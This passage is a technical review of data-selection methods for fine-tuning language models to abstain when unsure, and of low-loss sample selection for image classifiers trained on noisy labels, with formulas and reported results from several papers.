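GeoDe selects which questions to keep based on the model's activations. Other methods use how consistently the model answers, how its answers change after a little training, or how each example would change its parameters. These methods differ most on questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Ten right or ten wrong

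An and colleagues compared GeoDe with R-Tuning-01, which samples ten replies to each question, grades them against the reference answer, and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong.

If each reply is right with probability p, independently of the others, a question survives with probability

p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰.

| Chance of a right reply (p) | Chance that the question survives |
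|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |

The formula is symmetrical, so the filter keeps a question with p = 0.1 as often as one with p = 0.9. It discards about two-thirds of the questions that the model gets right nine times in ten, even though these are hardly doubtful cases.

Suppose the values of p in a pool of questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The filter then keeps 2/11 of the questions, or 18%. Questions with p between 0.3 and 0.7 make up 40% of the pool but only 2% of those kept. Real pools probably have more questions near the two ends, so the filter would keep more overall, but it would keep the same fraction at each p and still remove nearly all the questions in the middle.

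In return, the labels become very reliable. Grading a single reply labels a question with p = 0.9 as unknown one time in ten, while requiring ten wrong replies in a row does so once in ten billion times. The model can still be less than certain of an answer it gets right ten times in a row. In the evenly spread pool, the average p among the surviving known questions is 11/12, or about 0.92.

An and colleagues tried the filter only on Qwen3-8B, where it beat plain R-Tuning's combined F1 by 1.2 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA the whole gain came from abstaining, since the answering F1 fell slightly. The before-answer version of GeoDe gained about twice as much, but the after-answer version did no better than the filter, which is much simpler.

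### Measuring uncertainty without the answers

R-Tuning-01 needs reference answers to grade the model's replies, so it doesn't work on unlabelled questions. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) replaces the grading with a measure of how much the model's replies to the same question differ in meaning.

The model generates one standard reply with almost no randomness, then ten more with high randomness. A second language model compares these ten in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other, given the question. Semantic entropy is the same entropy R-Tuning-U uses, but calculated from each group's share of the ten replies.

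If seven replies name Paris and three name Lyon, in ten differently worded sentences, the semantic entropy is 0.61. R-Tuning-U, which compares the replies as strings, would count ten different answers and get 2.3, the maximum. When the semantic entropy is above a chosen threshold, the training target becomes "I don't know the answer." Otherwise the target is the model's own standard reply. The semantic-entropy method replaces labels but discards no questions, so it keeps those of medium difficulty.

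Tjandra and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 2,000 training questions from each dataset. Their score is a distance from a perfect model,

AED = √((I² + (N − C)²) / 2N²),

where I is the number of wrong answers, C the number of right ones and N the number of questions. Lower is better. A model that answers everything and gets 70% right scores 0.30, and one that refuses everything scores 0.71.

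| Test | Original model | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Full sentences, other datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
| Short answers, other datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 |

Grouping by meaning matters a lot for full sentences but very little for short answers, because short answers with the same meaning usually have similar wording. The results also depend on the model that does the grouping. The table uses Llama-3-70B-Instruct. With the much smaller DeBERTa, the full-sentence scores were 0.411 and 0.432, worse than the original model's score without fine-tuning.

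The method also uses some reference answers. Tjandra and colleagues trained a model at each of nine thresholds and picked the one with the lowest AED on a validation set with known answers. The same-dataset rows report results on that same validation set, so the entropy results there are the best of nine attempts, while R-Tuning had only one. The rows for other datasets avoid this problem, and semantic entropy still leads in both.

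### Conflicts between training targets

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked why models refuse so many questions they could have answered. They found two kinds of conflict in R-Tuning's data and built a selector, CRaFT, to remove both.

A *static conflict* occurs when two questions put the model in nearly the same state but have opposite training targets. For example, the model correctly answers that Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in Chicago. It gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. R-Tuning therefore trains it to answer the O'Hare question and decline the Rockford one.

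If the model can't distinguish such states, its loss is lowest when the probability it gives to "I don't know" equals the share of those questions that have this target. At test time it normally picks the most probable opening, so if most of the targets are refusals, it will refuse all of those questions, including the one about O'Hare. Even a minority of refusal targets can be enough, because refusals all begin the same way, while different answers split the remaining probability. For example, a model that gives 0.4 to "I don't know", 0.35 to one answer and 0.25 to another will refuse.

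A *dynamic conflict* arises when a model starts to answer a question correctly during fine-tuning but its target is still "I don't know". In one example, the model's first answer is that one Scottish league team has a name ending in "United". This is wrong, so the target becomes "I don't know". Partway through fine-tuning, the model starts to give the right answer, three, but the target doesn't change. Each later pass through the data trains the model to decline a question it can answer, and it may also start to decline other questions it can answer equally well.

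CRaFT looks for dynamic conflicts with a rehearsal run, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions it already answers almost perfectly and then measures every question again. An extended version of *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) reports results for Llama3-8B-Instruct. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 5,175 questions started with a correctness below 0.5, and 3,571 of them (69%) improved. On TriviaQA, 5,034 of the 42,457 questions that started below 0.5 improved (12%).

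The 69% overstates how many questions the model learned to answer. On MMLU, correctness is the probability of the right option, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as an improvement. On TriviaQA, it is the share of ten replies that are correct, so it can change only in steps of 0.1.

The full selection works as follows:

1. CRaFT measures correctness and certainty. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between the ten replies, and for multiple choice it is the negative entropy over the options.
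2. Questions with correctness at or above a threshold become known candidates. The rest become unknown candidates, but only if their correctness fell in the rehearsal run.
3. CRaFT keeps the known candidates with the highest certainty and the unknown candidates with the lowest, in a ratio of one to four.

Taken literally, the second step of the published algorithm discards the clearest unknown questions in TriviaQA, the ones the model got wrong all ten times, because their correctness is already 0 and can't fall. The experiments may have treated questions with unchanged correctness differently. If they didn't, CRaFT's unknown examples from TriviaQA are all questions the model sometimes gets right.

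### Better refusals, but more of them

Zhu, Ma and colleagues score models with the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS). If c and w are the percentages of right and wrong answers after training, and c₀ and w₀ those before, their definition reduces to

THS = c − w · (c₀ / w₀).

Refusing at random leaves the score at zero. A wrong answer costs about two right ones on MMLU but only two thirds of one on Natural Questions, because the cost rises with the original model's accuracy. The results for Llama3-8B-Instruct are:

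| Method | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | MMLU THS | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.0 | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0.0 |
| Prompt only | 50.0% | 17.0% | 15.6 | 53.9% | 20.8% | 12.0 |
| R-Tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 20.4 | 45.4% | 13.2% | 18.8 |
| CRaFT without rehearsal | 57.5% | 15.3% | 27.2 | 49.1% | 18.0% | 12.8 |
| CRaFT without certainty | 62.1% | 18.4% | 25.0 | 43.0% | 11.2% | 20.5 |
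| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 34.0 | 43.5% | 10.9% | 21.5 |

CRaFT has the best THS on both sets, but it doesn't reduce refusals, which is strange for a method meant to reduce excessive refusal. On MMLU, refusals rise from 14.5% under R-Tuning to 37.1%, and the extra refusals remove 12.0 points of wrong answers and 10.6 points of right ones. That is much better than refusing at random, since three quarters of R-Tuning's answers were right.

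On TriviaQA, selecting by certainty without the rehearsal run gives a lower THS than R-Tuning. The size of the rehearsal run also matters on MMLU, where 200, 500, 1,000 and 1,629 questions gave scores of 27.7, 28.4, 34.0 and 31.2. The main table uses the best of these, though all four beat R-Tuning.

Removing static conflicts might also discard useful examples, such as the airport questions. Two questions that look almost the same but need different replies could teach a model to rely on more than the wording. If the model's state differs even slightly between O'Hare and Rockford, training on both would encourage the model to use that difference. Otherwise, the pair only adds noise. CRaFT selects examples by certainty, without checking whether such a difference exists.

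### Choosing examples by their gradients

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, predicted the effect of each example before training on it. The gradient of the loss on an example determines the direction in which training on its target would move the model's parameters. For a small training step of size η on example x, the loss on another example y falls by approximately η g(x)·g(y), where g is the gradient. If the two gradients point the same way, training on x also lowers the loss on y.

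GRAIT first divides the questions into known and unknown by correctness, with a threshold of 0.5. It then calculates g(x) for each unknown question with "I don't know" as the target, and compares it with two averages. One is the average gradient over the unknown questions, ḡᵤ. The other, ḡₖ, is the average over the known questions if they too had "I don't know" as their target. GRAIT keeps the unknown questions with the highest g(x)·ḡᵤ and gives each a weight proportional to

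exp(g(x)·(ḡᵤ − ḡₖ) / 0.05).

Suppose question A scores 0.10 against the unknown average and 0.09 against the known one, while question B scores 0.08 and 0.02. Training on A would teach more refusal, but almost as much of it would carry over to known questions. The differences are 0.01 for A and 0.06 for B, so B gets e (about 2.7) times the weight of A.

With Llama3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, GRAIT got a THS of 36.4, against 34.0 for CRaFT and 20.4 for R-Tuning. Its lead was larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training, where it scored 34.3 against 21.4 and 12.2. Removing the weights lowered GRAIT's MMLU score only slightly, to 35.5.

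On TriviaQA, the training method made more difference than the selector in these experiments. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and got 18.5 for GRAIT, 2.0 for CRaFT and −0.5 for R-Tuning. The earlier CRaFT experiments trained the whole model and got 21.5 for CRaFT and 18.8 for R-Tuning, both higher than GRAIT's score with LoRA.

The most useful experiment concerns the known questions, which GRAIT chooses without gradients, by taking those with the highest correctness. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues replaced these with random known questions, and then with the ones the model was least reliable on:

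| Known questions used | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | MMLU THS | ARC-Challenge THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness | 50.4% | 6.9% | 36.4 | 34.3 |
| Random | 61.4% | 20.5% | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0% | 25.3% | 12.9 | −0.2 |

This is strong evidence that easy known questions improve the score. With random ones, GRAIT does no better than R-Tuning on MMLU, despite its carefully chosen unknown questions. However, borderline known questions preserved far more right answers than easy ones, 64.0% against 50.4%. A model trained to answer only questions it is nearly sure of seems to learn to require high confidence before answering, which raises THS on MMLU but makes the model refuse many questions that the original model got right.

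Zhu, Jiang and colleagues concluded that selecting examples can reduce excessive refusal but not eliminate it. They measured how much training on each unknown example would increase refusal on other unknown questions and on known ones, and found a correlation of 0.886 between the two effects. Training on an "I don't know" example apparently mainly makes the model say "I don't know" more often, whether or not it knows the answer.

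### When the model is consistently wrong

If the model wrongly replies "New York" all ten times when asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, each selector handles the question differently.

| Method | Grades answers during selection? | What happens to the question |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning-01 | yes | stays, with "I don't know" as the target |
| Semantic entropy | no | stays, with "New York" as the target |
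| CRaFT | yes | ranks last among the unknown candidates, so it usually goes |
| GRAIT | yes | stays with "I don't know" if its gradient ranks high enough |

No semantic entropy threshold can filter out a mistake the model repeats every time, because ten identical replies have an entropy of 0. The immediate damage may be small, since the model already says "New York" and training it to repeat that answer changes little. But the training teaches the model to decline when its replies vary rather than when they are wrong, so it gives the model no reason to doubt a mistake it makes consistently.

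CRaFT grades the replies, so it identifies unanimous mistakes as wrong, but it ranks questions by certainty and places these last. On TriviaQA it needs 8,000 unknown questions and has roughly 37,000 whose correctness did not rise, so a unanimous mistake has almost no chance of being selected. GRAIT doesn't use certainty. It may favour firm mistakes, because a model that is sure of "New York" gives "I don't know" a low probability, which means a high loss and often a large gradient. Nobody has checked how many of the questions it selects are firm mistakes.

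The right way to handle a question that the model firmly gets wrong depends on whether the model's state differs from its state when it knows the answer. If it does, it makes sense to keep the question, as R-Tuning-01 does, because it is one of the few that can teach the model to use that difference, and CRaFT drops a valuable example. If the states are the same, an "I don't know" target creates a static conflict with every known question that the model answers just as firmly. Dropping the question then prevents needless refusals, but the model will keep answering "New York".

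### Changing the targets instead

Keeping, dropping or weighting examples leaves their target responses unchanged. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares such methods with rewriting the target responses of the same examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models of one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 examples of general instruction data, not on a dedicated abstention set.

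Luo and colleagues used influence functions to find the examples that mattered most. These functions estimate how a slightly higher weight on one example would change a chosen measurement, here the probability that the model gives abstaining replies to 300 separate questions, mostly ones with false premises or no known answer. The estimate resembles GRAIT's product of gradients, with a correction for the curvature of the loss. They called the 1,600 examples (2.5%) predicted to most strengthen abstention "helpful" and the 1,600 predicted to most weaken it "harmful". They then retrained each model after deleting a group, doubling its weight or rewriting its replies, keeping the order of the data fixed.

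Deleting and doubling had weak effects that varied from model to model and sometimes went the wrong way. Other weights didn't help, and neither did changing the number of examples to 800 or 3,200. Rewriting the replies as refusals raised abstention clearly, and replacing them with statements of compliance lowered it. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

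| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten as refusals | Helpful examples rewritten as refusals | Harmful examples rewritten as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The choice of examples still mattered, since rewriting random ones had much less effect. On OLMo2-1B, choosing examples to rewrite with influence functions also worked better than using training loss, a probe or a plain product of gradients.

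These models abstained more, but they didn't become better at deciding when to abstain. Precision fell in all eight cases, by 9.3 points for OLMo2-7B with harmful examples rewritten, and the overall accuracy of the decision stayed within 1.5 points of the unchanged model. Luo and colleagues note that the gains were concentrated on the kinds of question they had targeted and were much smaller for questions that lacked context. So the models didn't simply refuse everything. But these tests measured only whether a model recognizes a false premise or an unanswerable question, not whether it knows if it has learned a fact such as where Blaine Willenborg was born.

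Deletion had a weak effect for Luo and colleagues, while in GeoDe selection helped and new labels alone did not. These results may not conflict, because GeoDe discards 75% of a set made entirely for abstention, whereas Luo and colleagues deleted at most 5% of a general set. In addition, GeoDe's baselines had already replaced many answers with "I don't know", which is the same operation as rewriting. Rewriting probably produces most of the change in behaviour in all of these methods, and selection adjusts where that change applies.

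That makes relabelling worth trying on questions that selectors now discard. CRaFT drops the Scottish league question when the rehearsal run shows that the model can learn to answer it. It could instead keep the question and restore "three" as the target. A question that the model gets right four times in ten could keep its answer with "I am unsure" attached, as in the main version of R-Tuning. Both changes would remove a misleading target without losing the question. The labels would need to be accurate, because if 1,600 rewritten replies can shift abstention by 20 points, wrong replies can presumably do similar harm.

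## What low-loss selection does to classifiers

Researchers often test low-loss selection on image classifiers by taking correctly labelled pictures and deliberately corrupting some of the labels, so they can check exactly what the selector removes. Low-loss selection removes many wrong labels, but it also removes correct labels on unusual pictures, and sometimes every correct label in a class.

### Why a low loss suggests a correct label

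A large network can memorise its whole training set, even if the labels are random. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on random labels or random inputs, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the exceptions. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" has a high loss for a while, because the network learns to recognise dogs before it memorises that photograph.

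*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a version of this for a small network with two classes. Each training example has two parts, a signal that depends only on its true class and a random part unique to it. Fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random. Learning the signal lowers the loss on all the correctly labelled examples, while memorising one random part helps with only one example, so the network mainly learns the signal at first.

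At the end of this first stage, the network assigns every training example to its true class, whatever its label. The loss on an example is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is positive if the network agrees with the given label and negative if it doesn't. At m = 0 the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Every correct label therefore has a loss of at most 0.69 and every wrong label a loss of at least 0.69, so a selector with that cut-off would separate them perfectly.

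Mislabelled examples don't keep their higher loss, because as training continues the network memorises their random parts too. In an experiment with photographs from two CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of the labels flipped, the network's accuracy at predicting the flipped labels in the training set first fell and then rose to 100%. A selector therefore has to act after the network learns the pattern but before it memorises the mislabelled examples. The proof also assumes that labels are flipped at random, but human labelling mistakes are rarely random.

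### How Co-teaching selects

The standard example of low-loss selection is a method by Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*. It trains two networks side by side, with the same design but different random starting weights. For each batch of 128 pictures:

1. Each network calculates its loss on every picture.
2. Each network picks the pictures with the lowest loss.
3. Each network then trains on the pictures that the other one picked.

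The share of the batch that each network picks in epoch T (the Tth pass through the data) is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1),

where τ is usually the share of wrong labels, which Han and colleagues assume they know. With 45% wrong labels, the networks use nearly everything at the start, when there is little risk of memorising, and 55% of each batch from the tenth epoch on, or about 70 pictures.

The two networks exchange examples because a single network that picks its own training data reinforces its own mistakes. If it wrongly accepts a mislabelled picture, training on that picture lowers its loss and makes the network more likely to accept it again. Two networks with different starting weights make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

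The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test pictures. The single network is a version of MentorNet, an earlier method, in which the network selects its own low-loss examples.

| Wrong labels in training | No selection | Single network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
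| 45%, always the same wrong class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

Selection helps in every row, and the second network helps most when the errors are systematic. In the last row, all mislabeled pictures of a given class have the same wrong label, which gives the network a consistent false pattern to learn.

Dropping more examples than are mislabelled can improve accuracy. On MNIST with 45% of labels systematically wrong, Co-teaching reached 77.9% accuracy when it dropped 34% of each batch, 87.6% at 45% and 97.9% at 56%, but only 69.5% at 68%. Losing the extra examples probably did little harm at first because most handwritten examples of a digit look alike. GeoDe's scores on abstention data similarly rose and then fell as it kept fewer questions.

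### Correct labels on difficult pictures

A high loss can mean the label is wrong or the picture is hard to recognise. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, measured how often a low-loss selector confuses the two. The selector fits two bell curves to the losses in the training set and treats examples under the lower-loss curve as correctly labelled. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it kept an average of only 69.3% of the correctly labelled examples across four kinds of label error.

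Low-loss selection discarded a third of the pictures and favoured typical ones. Pan and colleagues recovered some of the discarded pictures by another method and compared random samples of them with the pictures that had been kept. The recovered pictures were more varied, showing apples in more settings and from more angles, and clocks with more designs. A classifier trained on typical apples has fewer opportunities to learn what other apples have in common with them.

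### Rare classes disappear

The damage is greater when some classes are much smaller than others. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for handling wrong labels on seven medical image datasets. One dataset, DermaMNIST, has 7,008 training pictures of skin lesions in seven classes. They changed about 20% of the labels, favouring wrong labels to which a trained classifier gave higher probability.

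Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled pictures from the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled picture from two of the small classes. Its final accuracy on both was zero. The network had been trained on few examples of these classes, so their correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels elsewhere. Co-teaching's best overall accuracy was 74.4%, while a network trained on all the data, including the wrong labels, reached 80.6%.

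With half of the labels wrong, Co-teaching scored 65.7% overall, averaged over the last five epochs, and ordinary training scored 55.4%. But Co-teaching was still worse in most classes and made up for it in the largest one, a failure that an average over all pictures can easily hide.

The small classes in DermaMNIST might also be harder to recognise, so results on that dataset alone can't show that class size is the cause. Ma and colleagues took a fairly balanced set of tissue images, PathMNIST, and removed pictures until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. On the balanced version with 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class. On the unbalanced version, it still beat ordinary training in overall accuracy but did worse on the small classes. This is good evidence that class size itself matters.

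Tests with artificial label errors may also make selection look better than it is. On three medical datasets where the errors came from community health workers, clinical graders or automatic labelling, Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training over the last five epochs. The largest difference was on pictures of the retina, where Co-teaching scored 38.3% and ordinary training scored 46.4%.

### Selection feeds on itself

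Low-loss selection can make classes unequal in size even when they start equal. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 after corrupting 60% of the labels. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures in each class, but the selector took fewer from the classes that were harder to recognise. The network then learned these classes less well, which kept their losses high. As training went on, the selector took even fewer pictures from them and more from the classes that were already well represented.

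Co-teaching's second network doesn't prevent this. Exchanging selected examples helps when the networks make different mistakes, but a class that is hard for one network is usually hard for the other.

The same thing could happen in abstention fine-tuning if the method reselects questions during training. Each time the selector dropped a question like the one about the obscure village whose river the model can name, the model would become more inclined to decline such questions, so the next one would have an even higher loss. GeoDe and R-Tuning-01 select only once, before fine-tuning, so any bias in their selection remains but doesn't grow.

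### Wrong labels that look easy

Some mislabelled examples have a low loss almost from the start of training. If people regularly label trucks as automobiles, many pictures share the same mistake, and the network learns it like any other pattern. Pan and colleagues explain that consistent errors produce gradients that push the parameters in similar directions, while the gradients from random errors partly cancel out.

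The effect appears in the examples Co-teaching selects. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, measured the share of correct labels among the CIFAR-10 pictures it selected. When 30% of the labels were replaced at random, 95.3% of the selected labels were correct. When 40% of each class was relabelled as one particular other class, only 81.4% were correct. The second test had more errors as well as more consistent ones, so consistency probably accounts for only part of the difference.

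The same problem occurs on DermaMNIST. Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled pictures from the largest class, but it recognised that class no better than ordinary training did because it also kept many mislabelled pictures with low losses.

Abstention data can contain consistent errors of this kind. If the reference answer is "Netherlands" and the model says "Holland", R-Tuning's program labels the question as unknown. If it does this for every answer with a common alternative name, the model can learn to decline such questions, and the wrong labels will then have a low loss. Low-loss selection would therefore miss these errors, which better grading would fix.

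### Comparing losses within a class

Gui and colleagues worked out when low-loss selection should succeed. If labellers' mistakes depend only on the true class, a network that minimises the average cross-entropy loss outputs, for each picture, the probability that a labeller would give it each label. For example, if labellers call 60% of cats "cat" and 40% "dog", the network gives a cat picture 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog".

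Losses are therefore comparable only among pictures with the same label. Suppose labellers recognise class A 40% of the time and mistake it for each of two other classes 30% of the time. Suppose also that they recognise class B 55% of the time and otherwise call it C.

| Picture | Label | Loss of the ideal network |
|---|---|---|
| A | A (correct) | −ln 0.40 = 0.92 |
| B | B (correct) | −ln 0.55 = 0.60 |
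| B | C (wrong) | −ln 0.45 = 0.80 |

A single cut-off at 0.85 would discard all the correct A labels and keep the wrong C labels. If the selector instead ranks the pictures labelled C among themselves, real Cs rank above mislabelled Bs, provided labellers give the label C to real Cs more often than to pictures of any other class.

Gui and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with label errors between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, at a rate of 40%. Of the labels Co-teaching selected, 90.6% were correct. Selecting by each picture's average loss over all epochs gave 92.0%, and also ranking the pictures separately within each class raised this to 95.0%. When the errors were random and spread evenly over the classes, ranking by class made almost no difference, as the theory predicts.

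This is a reason to rank known and unknown questions separately in abstention data. Every unknown question has the same target, "I don't know", while each known question has its own answer. The model learns to produce the shared target after a little training, and a single loss cut-off could then easily keep mostly refusals.

But ranking questions within each label would still drop the one about the obscure village. Most questions labeled "known" concern more famous things, so it would still have one of the highest losses in that group. To keep it, the selector would have to rank questions within each combination of label and fame, which requires someone to suspect beforehand that fame matters.

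### Following the trend instead of the level

Confidence tracking, Pan and colleagues' method for recovering difficult pictures, tracks how the network's predictions change during training. After each epoch, it records the gaps between the probability of a picture's given label and that of each other class. It keeps the picture if a standard statistical test for trends shows that all the gaps tend to rise. It then adds these pictures to those a loss-based selector has already chosen.

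Suppose two pictures have the label "dog", and the second actually shows a cat. These are invented probabilities:

| Picture | "Dog", first epoch | "Cat", first epoch | "Dog", later | "Cat", later | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly lit dog | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.15 |
| Cat | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.02 to −0.15 |

Both pictures have the same loss at the later epoch, −ln 0.30 = 1.20, so no loss cut-off could separate them then, but their gaps move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-100, adding confidence tracking to the bell-curve selector raised the share of correct labels it found from 69.3% to 82.4% without admitting many more wrong ones. Accuracy rose less, from 76.9% to 78.5% on average over eight tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

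### Giving rejected examples another chance

*Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that an example may have a high loss only because the selector has never let the network train on it. The paper's selector averages each example's loss over several epochs, limits the influence of extreme values, and subtracts a bonus that is larger the less often the example has been selected. A rarely selected example therefore eventually scores low enough to be selected for training. It may belong to a rare group if its loss then falls, and is more likely to be mislabeled if it doesn't.

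They tested this on MNIST after removing 99% of the pictures labelled 0 to 4, which left those digits with about 1% of the training set. With 10% label errors, the rare digits made up 0.09% of the examples that Co-teaching selected and 0.60% of those that the new method selected. The new method's 0.60% is still well below the digits' share of the data, but its test accuracy was nearly 30 points higher than that of the existing methods.

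The bonus has to be small, because mislabelled examples also go unselected for long periods, so the bonus leads to training on them too. Xia and colleagues chose the size of the bonus using a validation set whose labels also contain errors.

### When hard examples contradict a shortcut

Hard examples matter more when they are the only ones that contradict a shortcut than when they are merely unusual. A common test is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and the rest on land. A network can classify most of the training pictures correctly from the background alone, but the 56 waterbirds on land are then among those it is most likely to get wrong.

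In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a network briefly, collected the training examples it got wrong, and trained a second network with much more weight on those examples. They scored the second network by worst-group accuracy, which on Waterbirds is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's sex.

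| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Just Train Twice, average | Just Train Twice, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 88.0% | 81.1% |

*Just Train Twice* gives more weight to examples with a high loss early in training, while Co-teaching discards them. On Waterbirds, Co-teaching would probably remove many of the waterbirds on land, and the background would then predict the label even better. On a dataset with many wrong labels, *Just Train Twice* would put extra weight on the mislabeled examples. It also needs a validation set that records each example's group, which is used to choose how long to train the first network and how much weight to add.

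Confidence tracking probably wouldn't keep pictures of waterbirds on land from being discarded. It relies on the correct label gaining probability faster than any other early in training. If the network first learns to predict "landbird" from a land background, then "landbird" gains probability faster on these pictures, and both their trend and their loss make them look mislabelled.

### Ambiguous examples and new data

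In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) separated two kinds of difficult example in language tasks, hard and ambiguous. After each epoch, they recorded the probability the model gave the labelled answer for each training example, then calculated the mean and standard deviation across epochs. The probability stays high for easy examples, stays low for hard ones, and varies a lot for ambiguous ones. Many of the hard examples were mislabelled.

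They then trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, on either all of WinoGrande, its most ambiguous third, or its easiest third. WinoGrande is a set of sentences in which the model has to work out what a word refers to. After training on the most ambiguous third, the model got about 79% right on WinoGrande's validation questions and 88% on a related, older test. Training on the full set gave about 80% and 86%. Training on the easiest third gave the lowest scores on both tests, 69% and 84%.

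When Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only a small number of the most ambiguous examples, training sometimes failed altogether, and mixing in some easy examples fixed it.

This result is only suggestive for abstention. A WinoGrande sentence is ambiguous to the model while it is learning, but it has a right answer that people can agree on. A factual question that the model gets right half the time also has a right answer, but abstention training labels the question "known" or "unknown", and neither label is correct.

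### When removing hard examples weakens a shortcut

Dropping hard examples can weaken a shortcut rather than strengthen it. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that networks learn a shortcut mainly from a small share of the examples that contain it, the ones where the features that define the class are hard to learn. Removing these examples weakened the shortcut, even though many others containing it stayed in the training set.

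A network can correctly label a clear photograph of a waterbird on water using either the bird or the background. If reeds half hide the bird, the background is easier to use, and training on the picture strengthens the link between water and the label. Removing that picture from the training set removes some of the training signal that teaches the network to use the background.

The strength of the shortcut determines which of these examples have a high loss. If the background is the easiest thing to learn, the network learns it first and has a high loss on waterbirds on land. With a weak shortcut, it starts by learning the birds, so the half-hidden ones have a high loss instead. Mulchandani and Kim focused on weak shortcuts, while Waterbirds has a strong one, so their result doesn't contradict *Just Train Twice*.

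| Hard example | What makes it hard | Likely effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | the background suggests the wrong class | strengthens the shortcut |
| Half-hidden waterbird on water | the bird is difficult to see | weakens the shortcut |
| Landbird with the label "waterbird" | the label is wrong | usually improves accuracy |

A broader comparison is another reason not to state a general rule. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five measures of difficulty and five ways of selecting examples on ten datasets with known shortcuts in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. Preferring difficult examples sometimes produced a training set in which the shortcut predicted the label less well, but the networks trained on it weren't reliably more robust. Selecting examples by how the network learned them, such as by their loss,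 was more likely to worsen the bias than selecting them by how similar they were to one another.

All three kinds of example have counterparts among abstention questions. Suppose the shortcut is to decline questions about obscure names. The question about the village whose river the model can name is like a waterbird on land, and dropping it removes evidence against the shortcut. Now take a question about another obscure village, labeled "unknown", that the model answers correctly four times in ten. This question is like the half-hidden bird. The model's state doesn't determine the label, but the rarity of the name predicts it, so training on the question encourages the shortcut and dropping it may help.

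A selector that removes borderline questions could strengthen or weaken the shortcut, depending on whether it removes more questions that contradict the shortcut or more that support it. Researchers could check this before fine-tuning by measuring how well the fame of the name predicts the label in the full set and in the selected set. If it predicts the label much better in the selected set, the selector has removed evidence against the shortcut. The opposite result would be encouraging, but Dharmasiri and colleagues' experiments show that it would not guarantee that the model avoids the shortcut.

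### A question that has no clean label

A photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat" still has a true label, and discarding the example loses only the picture. But if a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a program that grades a single reply will label the question "known" 60% of the time and "unknown" 40% of the time. Neither label is a mistake, because each correctly records one reply.

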